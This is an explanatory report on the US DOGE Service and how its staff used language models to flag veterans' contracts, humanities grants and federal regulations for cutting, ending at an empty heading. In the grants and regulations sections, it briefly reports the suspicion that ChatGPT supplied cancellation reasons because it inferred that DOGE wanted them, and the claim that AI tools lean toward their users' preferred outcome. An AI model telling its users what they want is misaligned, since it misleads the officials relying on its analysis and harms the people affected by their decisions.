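# The US DOGE Service and its use of AI in federal cost-cutting

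## What was the US DOGE Service, and what remains of it?

The US DOGE Service (USDS) is a technology office in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. It was called the US Digital Service until 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, when he signed an executive order that renamed it and created a temporary organization inside it. The new name came from the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting project that Trump had announced after the election and that the businessman Elon Musk came to lead. The name DOGE covered the renamed office, the temporary organization, small teams in the federal agencies and some people in the White House, but DOGE was never legally a department.

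In 2025, people working under the DOGE name reviewed the government's contracts, grants, regulations and staff for things to cut, partly using AI, and gained access to large stores of government records. The temporary organization ended on 4 July 2026, but the US DOGE Service has no end date.

### The office before 2025

The Obama administration set up the US Digital Service in 2014 to prevent another failure like the launch of Healthcare.gov, the government's health-insurance website. The office hired engineers, designers and product managers and sent them to agencies that needed help with software. During the pandemic its staff helped build the website where households ordered free COVID tests, and they later worked with the tax authority on Direct File, a free online tax-filing service. The office had about 220 staff in 2024, on terms of one to four years, according to the Congressional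 Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

### The order of 20 January 2025

Under Trump's first plan for DOGE, in November 2024, Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy would lead it, and it would offer "advice and guidance from outside of Government" on regulations, spending and the structure of agencies. Ramaswamy left almost immediately. The following January, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), which put DOGE inside the government and gave it a much narrower subject. The order's stated purpose is to carry out the president's agenda "by modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity".

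Trump created the US DOGE Service from an existing office, the US Digital Service, which had belonged to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. It became a free-standing unit under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. Congress has passed no law establishing it. Amy Gleason, its acting administrator, told a court in March 2025 that the Service "has no independent statutory basis". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes her in *DOGE* (2026), its report on the project's personnel.

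Trump placed the DOGE temporary organization inside the Service, under the same administrator. Federal law allows such bodies for a limited time and lets their heads accept volunteers. This one had an 18-month agenda and was set to end on 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Trump's order specified that ending the temporary organization would not imply ending any of the order's other provisions, which is why the renamed office outlived the deadline.

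The DOGE teams linked USDS to the rest of the government. Each agency head had thirty days to set up a team of at least four employees, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. The agency head chose the members in consultation with the USDS administrator. The team lead coordinated with USDS and advised the agency head, so on paper the agency still decided whether to end a contract or dismiss an employee.

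Trump also directed agency heads to give USDS "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the law allowed, and required USDS to follow "rigorous data protection standards". The legal limits include the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how federal agencies may share records about individuals.

### Software on paper, cuts in practice

The order does not instruct anyone to cancel contracts or grants or to lay off staff, and it does not mention AI. Trump and Musk described DOGE very differently. Trump had promised "a smaller Government, with more efficiency and less bureaucracy" as a gift to the country on its anniversary. *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*, by Asher-Schapiro, Bing and colleagues, reports that Musk called DOGE a "wood chipper for bureaucracy" and said he was "deleting" agencies. The savings once promised were $2 trillion, when the federal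 budget was about $7 trillion a year.

The Congressional Research Service noticed the mismatch early. By 6 February 2025 its analysts were writing that the effort appeared to have gone beyond IT and personnel into procurement, real estate and the substantive work of agencies. The presidential orders that covered most of this came afterwards. GAO describes three of them:

- On 11 February Trump told agencies to prepare large-scale staff reductions and to consult their DOGE team leads on hiring.
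- On 19 February he told them to review their regulations, together with their DOGE teams and OMB, and to pick out candidates for repeal or change.
- On 26 February he told them to review contracts and grants, in consultation with the team leads, with the aim of cutting or redirecting spending.

Trump publicly announced before taking office that DOGE would cut costs, and the White House has consistently described this as a mandate from voters to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. But for the first three weeks, DOGE's main written charter was a plan to modernize software.

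The February orders also required a review of thousands of contracts, grants and rules, and DOGE staff gave part of that work to language models, AI systems that produce text in answer to written instructions. Those instructions are called the prompt, and their wording can determine what the system counts as wasteful or unnecessary. Language models can also produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as a contract value that appears nowhere in the contract. Agencies that want to repeal a rule must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets how agencies make rules and lets courts strike down unlawful agency action.

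### Who was DOGE?

Musk was widely assumed to be in charge of the US DOGE Service (USDS), but he had no position in it. He was a senior adviser to the president in the White House Office and a special government employee, a temporary appointee who may work at most 130 days a year. White House officials told a court in February 2025 that he did not belong to USDS. Two days later, Trump said publicly that Musk led the overall DOGE effort. Both statements could be true, because a presidential adviser can direct an effort without holding a post in the office that carries it out, but they made the formal chain of command seem to mean little. GAO's auditors later sent Musk two letters asking about his role. Both were signed for, but the auditors received no reply.

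The formal head was Gleason, a health-technology executive who had worked at the US Digital Service under both Trump and Biden. A USDS official swore that she had been acting administrator since 18 February 2025, and that only the acting administrator had authority over other USDS employees. It is less clear how far she ran DOGE. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the White House press secretary said Gleason had been in the post for weeks, but that three anonymous people with knowledge of the office said staff had not generally understood her to hold it. GovExec's *DOGE is about making government services easier to access, its head says* (2026) reported that some people who worked on the cuts under Musk later said they had never attended a DOGE meeting she led and had no idea what she did.

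Steve Davis, a senior adviser within USDS, hired people for the temporary organization before Gleason took over. In June 2025 the OMB director, Russell Vought, testified that Davis had led USDS. The administration had therefore given three people some version of the top job at various times, and GAO counts Vought as a fourth leader because the presidential orders gave him so much of the work.

Lower down, one person could have several employers. Agencies lent staff to USDS, USDS lent staff to agencies, and some people on loan later took a second job. By March 2025 Gleason worked for both USDS and the health department. One USDS volunteer also held positions at the health, justice, labor and treasury departments. When such a person opened a database or recommended a cancellation, it was not obvious who they were acting for. The unclear structure also contributes to a dispute over whether DOGE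 is an agency under public-records law. The watchdog group American Oversight says in *Everything We Know About DOGE (And Why We Don't Know More)* that DOGE has dodged that law.

It is unclear how many people worked for DOGE. GAO found 206 people who held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, at least 165 of them in USDS. That number is too small as a count of DOGE because it leaves out members of agency teams who had no job in the Executive Office. The Executive Office ignored GAO's requests for interviews, and by the cut-off date ten agencies had still not supplied the information GAO requested. The number is probably also too large in another respect, because GAO counted every USDS employee, including people who had joined the old Digital Service and may have had nothing to do with the cuts.

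### From Musk's departure to the end date

The main dates run as follows:

- 20 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14158.
- 18 February 2025: Gleason becomes acting administrator, by the sworn account.
- May 2025: Musk and Davis leave, and many DOGE staff follow.
- November 2025: The head of the government's personnel office says that DOGE has no centralized leadership.
- 4 July 2026: The DOGE temporary organization ends.

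In November, headlines declared DOGE dead after Reuters reported comments suggesting that it no longer existed. The personnel chief, Scott Kupor, had spoken of a lack of centralized leadership, but Defense One (2025) pointed out that Gleason still appeared to be at USDS, and the White House replied that DOGE remained integrated into the agencies. USDS posted that "nothing" had changed and that both the Service and the temporary organization were still operating. The government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, then gave an account that fits most of the evidence. According to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026), he said that DOGE was no longer a centralized entity and that its people now sat inside agencies and reported to the leaders there. The temporary organization still existed in law but had stopped working as a central command.

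*DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reported that DOGE shut down on 4 July without meeting its cost-cutting goals. According to *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026), the White House would not say two days before the deadline whether DOGE would officially close or already had. Vought told Congress that he planned no closing report, though he thought the work had "made some really important strides". The lawsuits continued after the shutdown. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the personnel office had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

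### What the Service and its former staff do now

By its own account, the US DOGE Service has returned to roughly the work of the old Digital Service. Chase Ausley, one of its three directors, told FedScoop in April 2026 that it had about 90 employees across agencies and would soon have close to 100. Asked whether layoffs and contract cuts were still part of the mission, Ausley said the organization was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies". It mostly recruits mid-career people and also helps interview candidates for Tech Force, a separate government program for younger technologists.

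Gleason gave a similar picture in May 2026, listing four priorities: better public services, recruiting technical talent, modernizing old systems (some run on code from 1964) and the way government buys software, and tackling fraud. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOGE Service Eyes Faster Procurement, AI to Modernize Government* (2026) reports that her examples of success included a quicker student aid application form and online passport renewal. Online renewal is weak evidence of the renamed office's success, since the State Department opened it to the general public in September 2024, four months before the order.

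The Service is also rebuilding after staff losses that the administration caused. Many of the old staff were laid off or resigned in protest. According to GovExec, the administration pushed out 20,000 technology employees across the government in 2025. Some of the original team stayed and continued working on public-facing projects, though experts told GovExec that DOGE had made such work harder by souring the public on the phrase "government modernization".

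Events since July 2026 are less clear. The White House had asked Congress for $35 million for the US DOGE Service, according to Bogardus and Waldman, but WTOP News' *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026) reports that the proposed budget contains no money for DOGE. Both could be right if WTOP is referring to the temporary organization. GAO's second report titled *DOGE* (2026), which is dated 29 September and covers data protection, says only that it is "possible" that USDS and the agency teams would continue their work. Gleason now leads a new technology office at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the large public health-insurance programs, as Jamison reported in September in *CMS Establishes Office of Health Technology & Products* (2026). It is uncertain whether she also still heads USDS.

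Many people who came in with DOGE have left the government, but others now hold ordinary government posts. An employee of the National Institutes of Health told Fortune (2025) in December that the health department still had plenty of DOGE personnel, now on its own payroll. Joe Gebbia, a DOGE associate, went on to head a White House initiative on the design of government services. Sam Corcos became the Treasury's top IT official and in August 2026 took on three more jobs at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. He now leads its technology arm and helps oversee its purchasing service and Login.gov, the government's sign-in system, according to Will (2026), in *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*.

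## How did AI mark contracts and grants for cancellation, and what was saved?

Trump's order of 26 February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Evidence from two agencies shows, almost step by step, how DOGE staff used a language model to do that work. A source leaked the code that DOGE used at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and a lawsuit forced the DOGE staff who had worked at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to testify under oath. In 2026, GAO's auditors examined how much money the cuts saved, but they did not test the AI tools.

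### Veterans Affairs and the "munchable" contracts

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, and it hires contractors for much of the supporting work. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer and founder of the e-commerce company Gumroad, began working there for DOGE on 17 March 2025, with 11 days left in the review period. The next day he finished the first version of a script for sorting contracts, using AI to help write it. He had no experience in health care or government and no formal training in AI.

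ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and Lavingia later explained his work to its reporters. The script ran each contract through a language model twice. The first pass extracted basic facts, such as the contract number and total value. The second marked contracts as "munchable" or not, using Lavingia's word for those the department could cancel.

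Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document (about 2,500 words), which in these contracts contain little more than summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract. ProPublica does not name the version but notes that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

Whether a contract was "munchable" depended mostly on how far removed its work was from patients. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), level 0 covered direct patient care, such as bedside nurses, and was safe. Level 1 included consultants whose work the department could not do itself. Contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were candidates for cutting, as was anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Lavingia also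 listed jobs that VA staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason.

Much of the prompt was too vague to apply. It did not define DEI or a "necessary consultant", and the model had to judge whether prices were reasonable without any guide to normal prices. Bringing work in-house also conflicted with the administration's own policy. Lavingia told ProPublica that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from filling such jobs.

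ProPublica also found that Lavingia had added clarifications in response to past errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts. He thought one passage probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have corrected for flagging too many, so each revision would have tended to lengthen the list.

Some of the model's choices were strange. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. Another contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model failed to extract any of the required details from that contract, but still marked it as munchable because it found no evidence of clinical support. A careful reviewer would have looked for the missing information before recommending cancellation.

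### The $34 million contracts

The errors in contract values were much larger. The model assigned a value of $34 million to each of about 1,100 contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000. At $34 million each, those contracts alone would have been worth about $37 billion.

ProPublica traced errors in the contract values to two causes. Sometimes the model used an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large value, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The second cause seems more likely for a figure that recurs 1,100 times, because government contracts share forms and standard clauses, but this is a guess. The model didn't need to extract the values at all, because the script could have looked up the correct ones in USAspending, the government's public spending database.

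Lavingia accepted that his approach had produced these errors and said that VA staff later corrected them. He said of the script, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." But he argued that there were far too many contracts to review by hand in 30 days, and that his list was only a starting point for other people. He published the code in late March, by his own account with Musk's approval, so that others could use and improve it. DOGE dismissed him in May after he gave an interview about his work.

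### How many contracts did the VA cancel?

The main numbers are these:

- The VA says it has 76,000 contracts and is reviewing all of them. Lavingia put the total at 90,000. It is unclear how many went through the script.
- The script flagged more than 2,000.
- The VA says it cancelled nearly 600. Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655, according to ProPublica.
- ProPublica confirmed at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were also on the script's list.

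Only the two dozen confirmed matches connect Lavingia's list to actual cancellations, and DOGE was already picking out VA contracts before he arrived. The evidence therefore does not establish that AI proposed 2,000 cancellations and staff approved 600 of them. The real overlap could be much larger, but members of Congress who asked for a full list of cancelled contracts said they had received incomplete ones full of errors. The confirmed matches include maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and blood-sample analysis for a VA research project. A match does not prove that the script caused the cancellation, since staff might have chosen the same contract without it.

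The VA defends the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care and that employees, including the specialists responsible for each contract, reviewed decisions at several levels. Lavingia likewise said that no contract ended "without human review".

Other VA employees anonymously told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In the earlier round of cuts, before the script existed, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. People were involved, but it is unclear how much time or information they had.

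### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The evidence of what human review involved is much better for the NEH, which funds research, museums and public programs in subjects like history and literature. Scholarly associations and authors sued over the cancellation of their grants. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which did not mention AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which showed that DOGE had used ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the process from those files and sworn testimony.

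NEH staff first sorted the grants themselves. To comply with Trump's orders against DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology" programs, they rated those awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then, on 12 March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE's Small Agencies Team met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants.

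Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", among them "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the grants he found into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and admitted under oath that these labels were subjective. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox, who did not read the applications, worked from the short descriptions in a spreadsheet, the size of each grant and the amount still unspent.

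Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each description with the same prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and then requested a factual reply of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. Fox testified that he gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and did not know how it understood the term.

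ChatGPT gave different answers for two grants involving veterans. One would have paid for discussions about Chinese American veterans, from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered yes, because the project recognized the contributions of Chinese Americans. The other brought veterans and other people in West Texas together to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT answered no, because the project "focuses on veterans".

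Some of ChatGPT's other yes answers are harder to explain, including those for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the digitization of old Boston Pops recordings. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is conjecture, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. The words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain these answers, since almost any humanities project relates to somebody's culture.

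Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he sent to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know they came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox then sent the termination notices from an address outside the NEH, signed with McDonald's typed name.

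In the first days of April, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history. It left about 40 grants from the Biden years in place. DOGE announced savings of $163 million.

According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), Cavanaugh said in his deposition that he did not regret that people had lost income because of the cuts, since it was more important to bring the federal deficit down from $2 trillion to close to zero. The claimed $163 million in savings, even if all of it was real, was less than a hundredth of one percent of that deficit.

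### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress gave that power to the NEH's chairperson and a presidential order cannot transfer it. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon found that his own emails contradicted this.

McMahon also found that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because DOGE singled out projects for a viewpoint it associated with DEI and for their connection to the Biden administration. The government had argued that it need not subsidize every kind of speech. She accepted that a new administration may, within the law, set different priorities for future grants, but not that it may cancel existing ones because it dislikes their ideas.

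The third ground is the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, where the testimony was especially damaging. When a lawyer asked Fox why a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a ChatGPT rationale and spared the grant. By this reasoning, an agency that adopts a model's classifications in an official decision is responsible for them.

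McMahon's first ground, that Fox and Cavanaugh lacked the authority to cancel the grants, does not depend on the use of ChatGPT. It would apply even if they had carefully read every application. Her ruling did not forbid agencies to review grants with a language model.

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the mass termination, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The order also covers future cuts made on the grounds she rejected, the Miami Herald reports. It does not automatically get the grantees paid. McMahon noted that they might need to sue separately for the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. An appeal would go to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed.

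### What GAO found on the Wall of Receipts

DOGE published its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which lists terminated contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (August 2026) examined the $110 billion claimed there for those three categories. DOGE claimed $215 billion overall, including other kinds of savings.

GAO's auditors compared the page with the government's own databases and tried to reproduce DOGE's calculations. They also chose 31 contracts and 12 grants to study more closely and checked all 264 leases. DOGE did not answer their questions. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign-aid agency, sent nothing on its contracts and grants, and a technical problem held up the health department's grant files. GAO could therefore examine only 21 contracts in detail, all from the defense and health departments and none from the VA.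 These contracts are not a representative sample, because GAO picked them from agencies with large claimed savings.

| | Number listed | Savings claimed | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,476 | $61.0 billion | No termination action on 2,503, which account for $27.4 billion |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | Method unverifiable for 96% of the savings |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | Overstated by $81.1 million |

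DOGE listed every one of the contracts as terminated. For some of the 2,503 that were not, the agency had reduced the contract in another way, so the $27.4 billion is not all fictional. Government records may also be slightly out of date, because USAID lost so many staff that several thousand of its terminations never reached the contracts database. (Elsewhere in the same report GAO puts the number of unterminated contracts at "almost 2,000".)

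A deeper problem is that the formula DOGE said it used can overstate savings. It takes the most the government could spend on a contract, including optional extensions, and subtracts what the government had already committed. But agencies often spend less than the maximum, and ending a contract early can cost money. GAO found that DOGE had followed this formula for only 27.5% of the contract savings.

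For some of the 21 contracts, the savings DOGE claimed were far from the actual results. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from an IT contract serving military clinics, although it had agreed with defense officials to leave that contract alone. It claimed another $4 billion from an Air Force IT contract that was still running. The Air Force had lowered that contract's spending limit by $3.75 billion, but could raise it again. The Air Force also cut more than $28 million from another contract, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without competition.

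GAO found that agencies had actually released $77.8 million from the 21 contracts. DOGE both overstated and understated savings. It listed none for a COVID testing contract from which the health department had withdrawn about $50 million.

DOGE's formula for grant savings uses the total value of each grant, which USAspending does not record. GAO tried three other formulas and could match DOGE's figures for only 2,334 grants, worth $1.9 billion of the claimed savings. The remaining figures might be right, but nobody outside DOGE can check them.

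The lease figures are small, and their errors are easier to identify. The individual leases on the page added up to $53.5 million, less than half the total shown there, and 108 of the 264 leases were already set to end before DOGE existed. GAO put the actual savings at $31.8 million, before subtracting moving costs and any penalties for leaving early. At least one attempted cut raised costs. A landlord refused to let the government withdraw a termination notice, so the government had to sign a new lease at over $1.5 million more per year.

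Gary Peters, one of two Democratic senators who had requested the audit, called DOGE "slapdash and deceptive" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans About Claimed Savings* (2026). GAO did not find that DOGE meant to deceive anyone. Its one recommendation was that the US DOGE Service display the data's known problems prominently on the page, and the Service did not comment.

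### Homeland Security

GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, published on 3 September 2026, shows the same gap between spending limits and actual money. The Department of Homeland Security said that ending contracts could avoid $10.5 billion in costs, but this figure assumes that it would have spent the maximum on every contract. GAO counted 438 contracts that the department fully or partly terminated between 20 January and 30 September 2025, and found that it had taken back a net $92 million from them. The true saving could be higher, since the department would probably have spent more on some of these contracts later.

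DOGE's direct part in these terminations was small. DOGE and the General Services Administration sent the department lists of contracts to consider ending, and the department's procurement office told GAO that only about 15 contracts on those lists were terminated. In March, under Trump's February order, the department's own divisions reviewed more than 17,000 contracts, sorted them by how essential they were, and proposed which to cut. The deputy secretary had to approve each termination.

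## How was AI used on regulations and the federal workforce?

Repealing a regulation takes longer than ending a contract, which an agency can do by sending a notice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them and explain its final decision. In 2025 DOGE staff built an AI tool to speed up almost every part of this process and tried it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). No agency is known to have repealed a rule on the tool's advice. DOGE also rushed to release a chatbot for office workers. Anonymous sources described plans to use AI to judge federal employees, but the evidence for those plans is much weaker.

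### The plan to cut 100,000 regulations

DOGE planned to use its "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to analyze about 200,000 federal regulations, and agencies would eliminate about half of them by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Agencies were supposed to finish their lists of deletions by 1 September 2025. The plan appeared in slides dated 1 July 2025, which the Washington Post obtained and reported on in an article by Hannah Natanson and colleagues (reposted in JL, 2025, *DOGE Builds AI Tool*).

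DOGE probably used "regulations" to mean sections, the short numbered units that the tool analyzes one at a time. A single rule can create or change dozens of sections, so counts of rules and sections can differ greatly. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the government's permanent rules, ran to 190,260 pages in 2023, according to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026).

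DOGE estimated that the law requires 38% of regulations and that agencies need another 12% for their own work. It considered the remaining 50% unnecessary and claimed that removing them would be worth $3.3 trillion a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors deregulation, worked out that DOGE got this figure by adding up outside estimates of compliance costs, lost investment, lost sales and enforcement costs, then dividing the total of just over $6.5 trillion by two.

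Cato objected that this counts some losses twice. The "compliance cost" was an estimate of lost national output, which already includes lost investment. Halving the total also assumes that every regulation costs about the same, but sections that nobody needs are unlikely to be the expensive ones. In one set of banking rules, one section with 1.5% of the words accounted for 47% of the violations regulators cited.

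In the slides, DOGE also claimed that the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks and written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulations. But a HUD spokesperson said that no decisions were complete. Both accounts could be accurate if DOGE counted the tool's recommendations as decisions. The Post could not confirm the claim about the consumer bureau.

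### Is SweetREX the same tool?

In August 2025, WIRED reported on an AI tool called SweetREX, in an article quoted at length in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. Its main developer was Christopher Sweet, a DOGE affiliate who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. Sweet told officials from several agencies that the tool ran mainly on Google's Gemini models. The plan was to offer it across the government.

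SweetREX and the Decision Tool are almost certainly the same software, or versions of it. The documents HUD released in 2026 include a reviewers' guide that combines the two names in its title, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). Slides in the same release include the promise of 93% time savings that the Post found in the July presentation. Democracy Forward, the nonprofit legal organization that obtained the documents through a Freedom of Information Act request, is more cautious. Its *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* treats SweetREX and the Decision Tool as two possible names for what HUD staff called "the system".

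### From spreadsheet to final rule

The HUD documents describe a process that runs from the first review of a regulation to its repeal:

1. The program collects each section of a regulation and the statutes cited as its legal authority. A language model compares them and recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. Policy staff receive a spreadsheet with one row per section. They mark whether they agree, disagree or want to exclude the section from the exercise, and lawyers review their answers.
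3. Lawyers upload the spreadsheet, and the software drafts a marked-up regulation and two alternative notices. One is an ordinary proposal for public comment. The other is a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.
4. Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.
5. After the comment period, the software groups the comments by argument. Lawyers select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

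Agency staff formally make every decision, but DOGE told them to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". To keep a section that the tool had marked as lacking a basis in statute, reviewers had to write about three or four sentences explaining why it was essential. They needed only one sentence to delete a section that the tool would have kept, and no explanation to agree with a deletion.

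The instructions did not stop staff from objecting to deletions, but they made objecting slower than accepting. Accepting a deletion takes one click, while objecting takes some research and writing. This difference matters most when staff are busy, such as when someone has several hundred rows to check.

The model's prompt was more than 8,000 words long and built around nine criteria, each a reason to delete a regulation. Four concern legal authority, such as whether a regulation goes beyond "the best reading" of the statute. Three concern economic harm, including costs to private parties that appear to outweigh the public benefits. The last two cover redundant text and racial classifications.

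It is unclear how the model was supposed to apply the economic criteria. The inputs DOGE listed were regulations and statutes, which rarely contain figures for costs and benefits. Without such figures, a model would have to guess from a rule's wording or rely on its training. One slide promised "basic economic impact" in the drafts, with more complex analysis to follow in about a month.

### How much time would it save?

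DOGE's claimed saving of 93% depends on how long the work takes without AI. A table in the HUD documents gives average hours per regulatory section. It lists 10 hours for lawyers to draft the proposal, 10 to analyze and respond to "100,000+ comments" and 10 to draft the final rule. With AI, the three tasks would take 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 hours.

Those figures add up to 30 hours without AI and 1.2 with it, a saving of 96%. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives slightly larger totals that include policy staff, 36 person-hours without AI and 2.4 with it, and these fit the 93% figure. At 36 person-hours each, 100,000 regulations would take 3.6 million, the same number of "man-hours" as in the July slides.

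The 36 hours seem to cover the whole process, with only 10 for reviewing the 100,000 comments, although FedScoop describes all 36 as review time. Ten hours would allow 0.36 seconds per comment, too little for a person to read one, and 36 hours would allow 1.3 seconds. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly.

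DOGE's figure looks more reasonable for a rule with many sections, because the hours are per section and one round of comments can cover the whole rule. For a rule with 100 sections, it would allow 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds per comment. Organized campaigns also send in many near-identical comments. Still, the numbers look like rough guesses, and the 93% did not come from a test.

If the estimate of how long the work takes people is too low, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed. The remaining 0.2 hours is more worrying, because it would give lawyers 12 minutes to check how a language model had summarized 100,000 comments.

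### The arguments for and against

James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, defended the project to the Post as a logical way to make progress within one presidential term. One person involved in the deregulation effort said agencies lacked the staff and time to write the notices by hand, partly because DOGE's own campaign had shrunk the workforce.

Supporters also point out that the government's rules are far too long for anyone to read in full. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) argues that AI is well suited to finding rules that are duplicated or depart from statute, so that staff know where to look. Ohio, Virginia and San Francisco offer modest precedents. Cato notes that they already use AI to remove outdated rules, such as a San Francisco requirement for regular reports on newspaper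 racks that no longer exist.

This is a good case for using AI as a search tool but a weaker one for making deletion the default, because a regulation that the law does not require can still be lawful and useful. Congress often permits an agency to make rules without requiring it to. Even if a model correctly finds that no statute requires a rule, that finding does not establish that the rule should be deleted. DOGE acknowledged this in its slides by setting aside 12% of regulations as needed by agencies.

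Deciding whether a rule exceeds an agency's authority is even harder. DOGE based its criteria partly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its powers, and may not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the ruling only vaguely describes how Congress can delegate authority, and that a language model could not make reasoned judgments about it.

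An anonymous HUD employee who took part in the review told the Post that the tool had made legal mistakes, finding regulations to be outside the statute in a couple of places where the agency's language was correct. This is a single account with no error rate. Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

A better model would not fix a biased instruction, though. A person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that AI tools tend to produce the outcome their users prefer, so a prompt that implied a deregulatory result would lead to more deletions. The full prompt is not public, and the released "default case" wording is in the guide for human reviewers. But a list of nine reasons to delete and none to keep also suggests a bias toward deletion.

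The Americans for Prosperity Foundation welcomes the tool but asks whether an AI summary of public comments, checked afterwards by staff, would legally count as meaningful consideration of them. It also warns about hallucinations. An agency usually has to defend a rule with the reasons it published at the time, so an invented fact could invalidate the whole rule, whereas a judge can withdraw a faulty opinion and correct it.

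DOGE told agencies that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court". Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants suggests otherwise, because she held the government responsible for the reasons it had adopted from ChatGPT.

### What became of the target?

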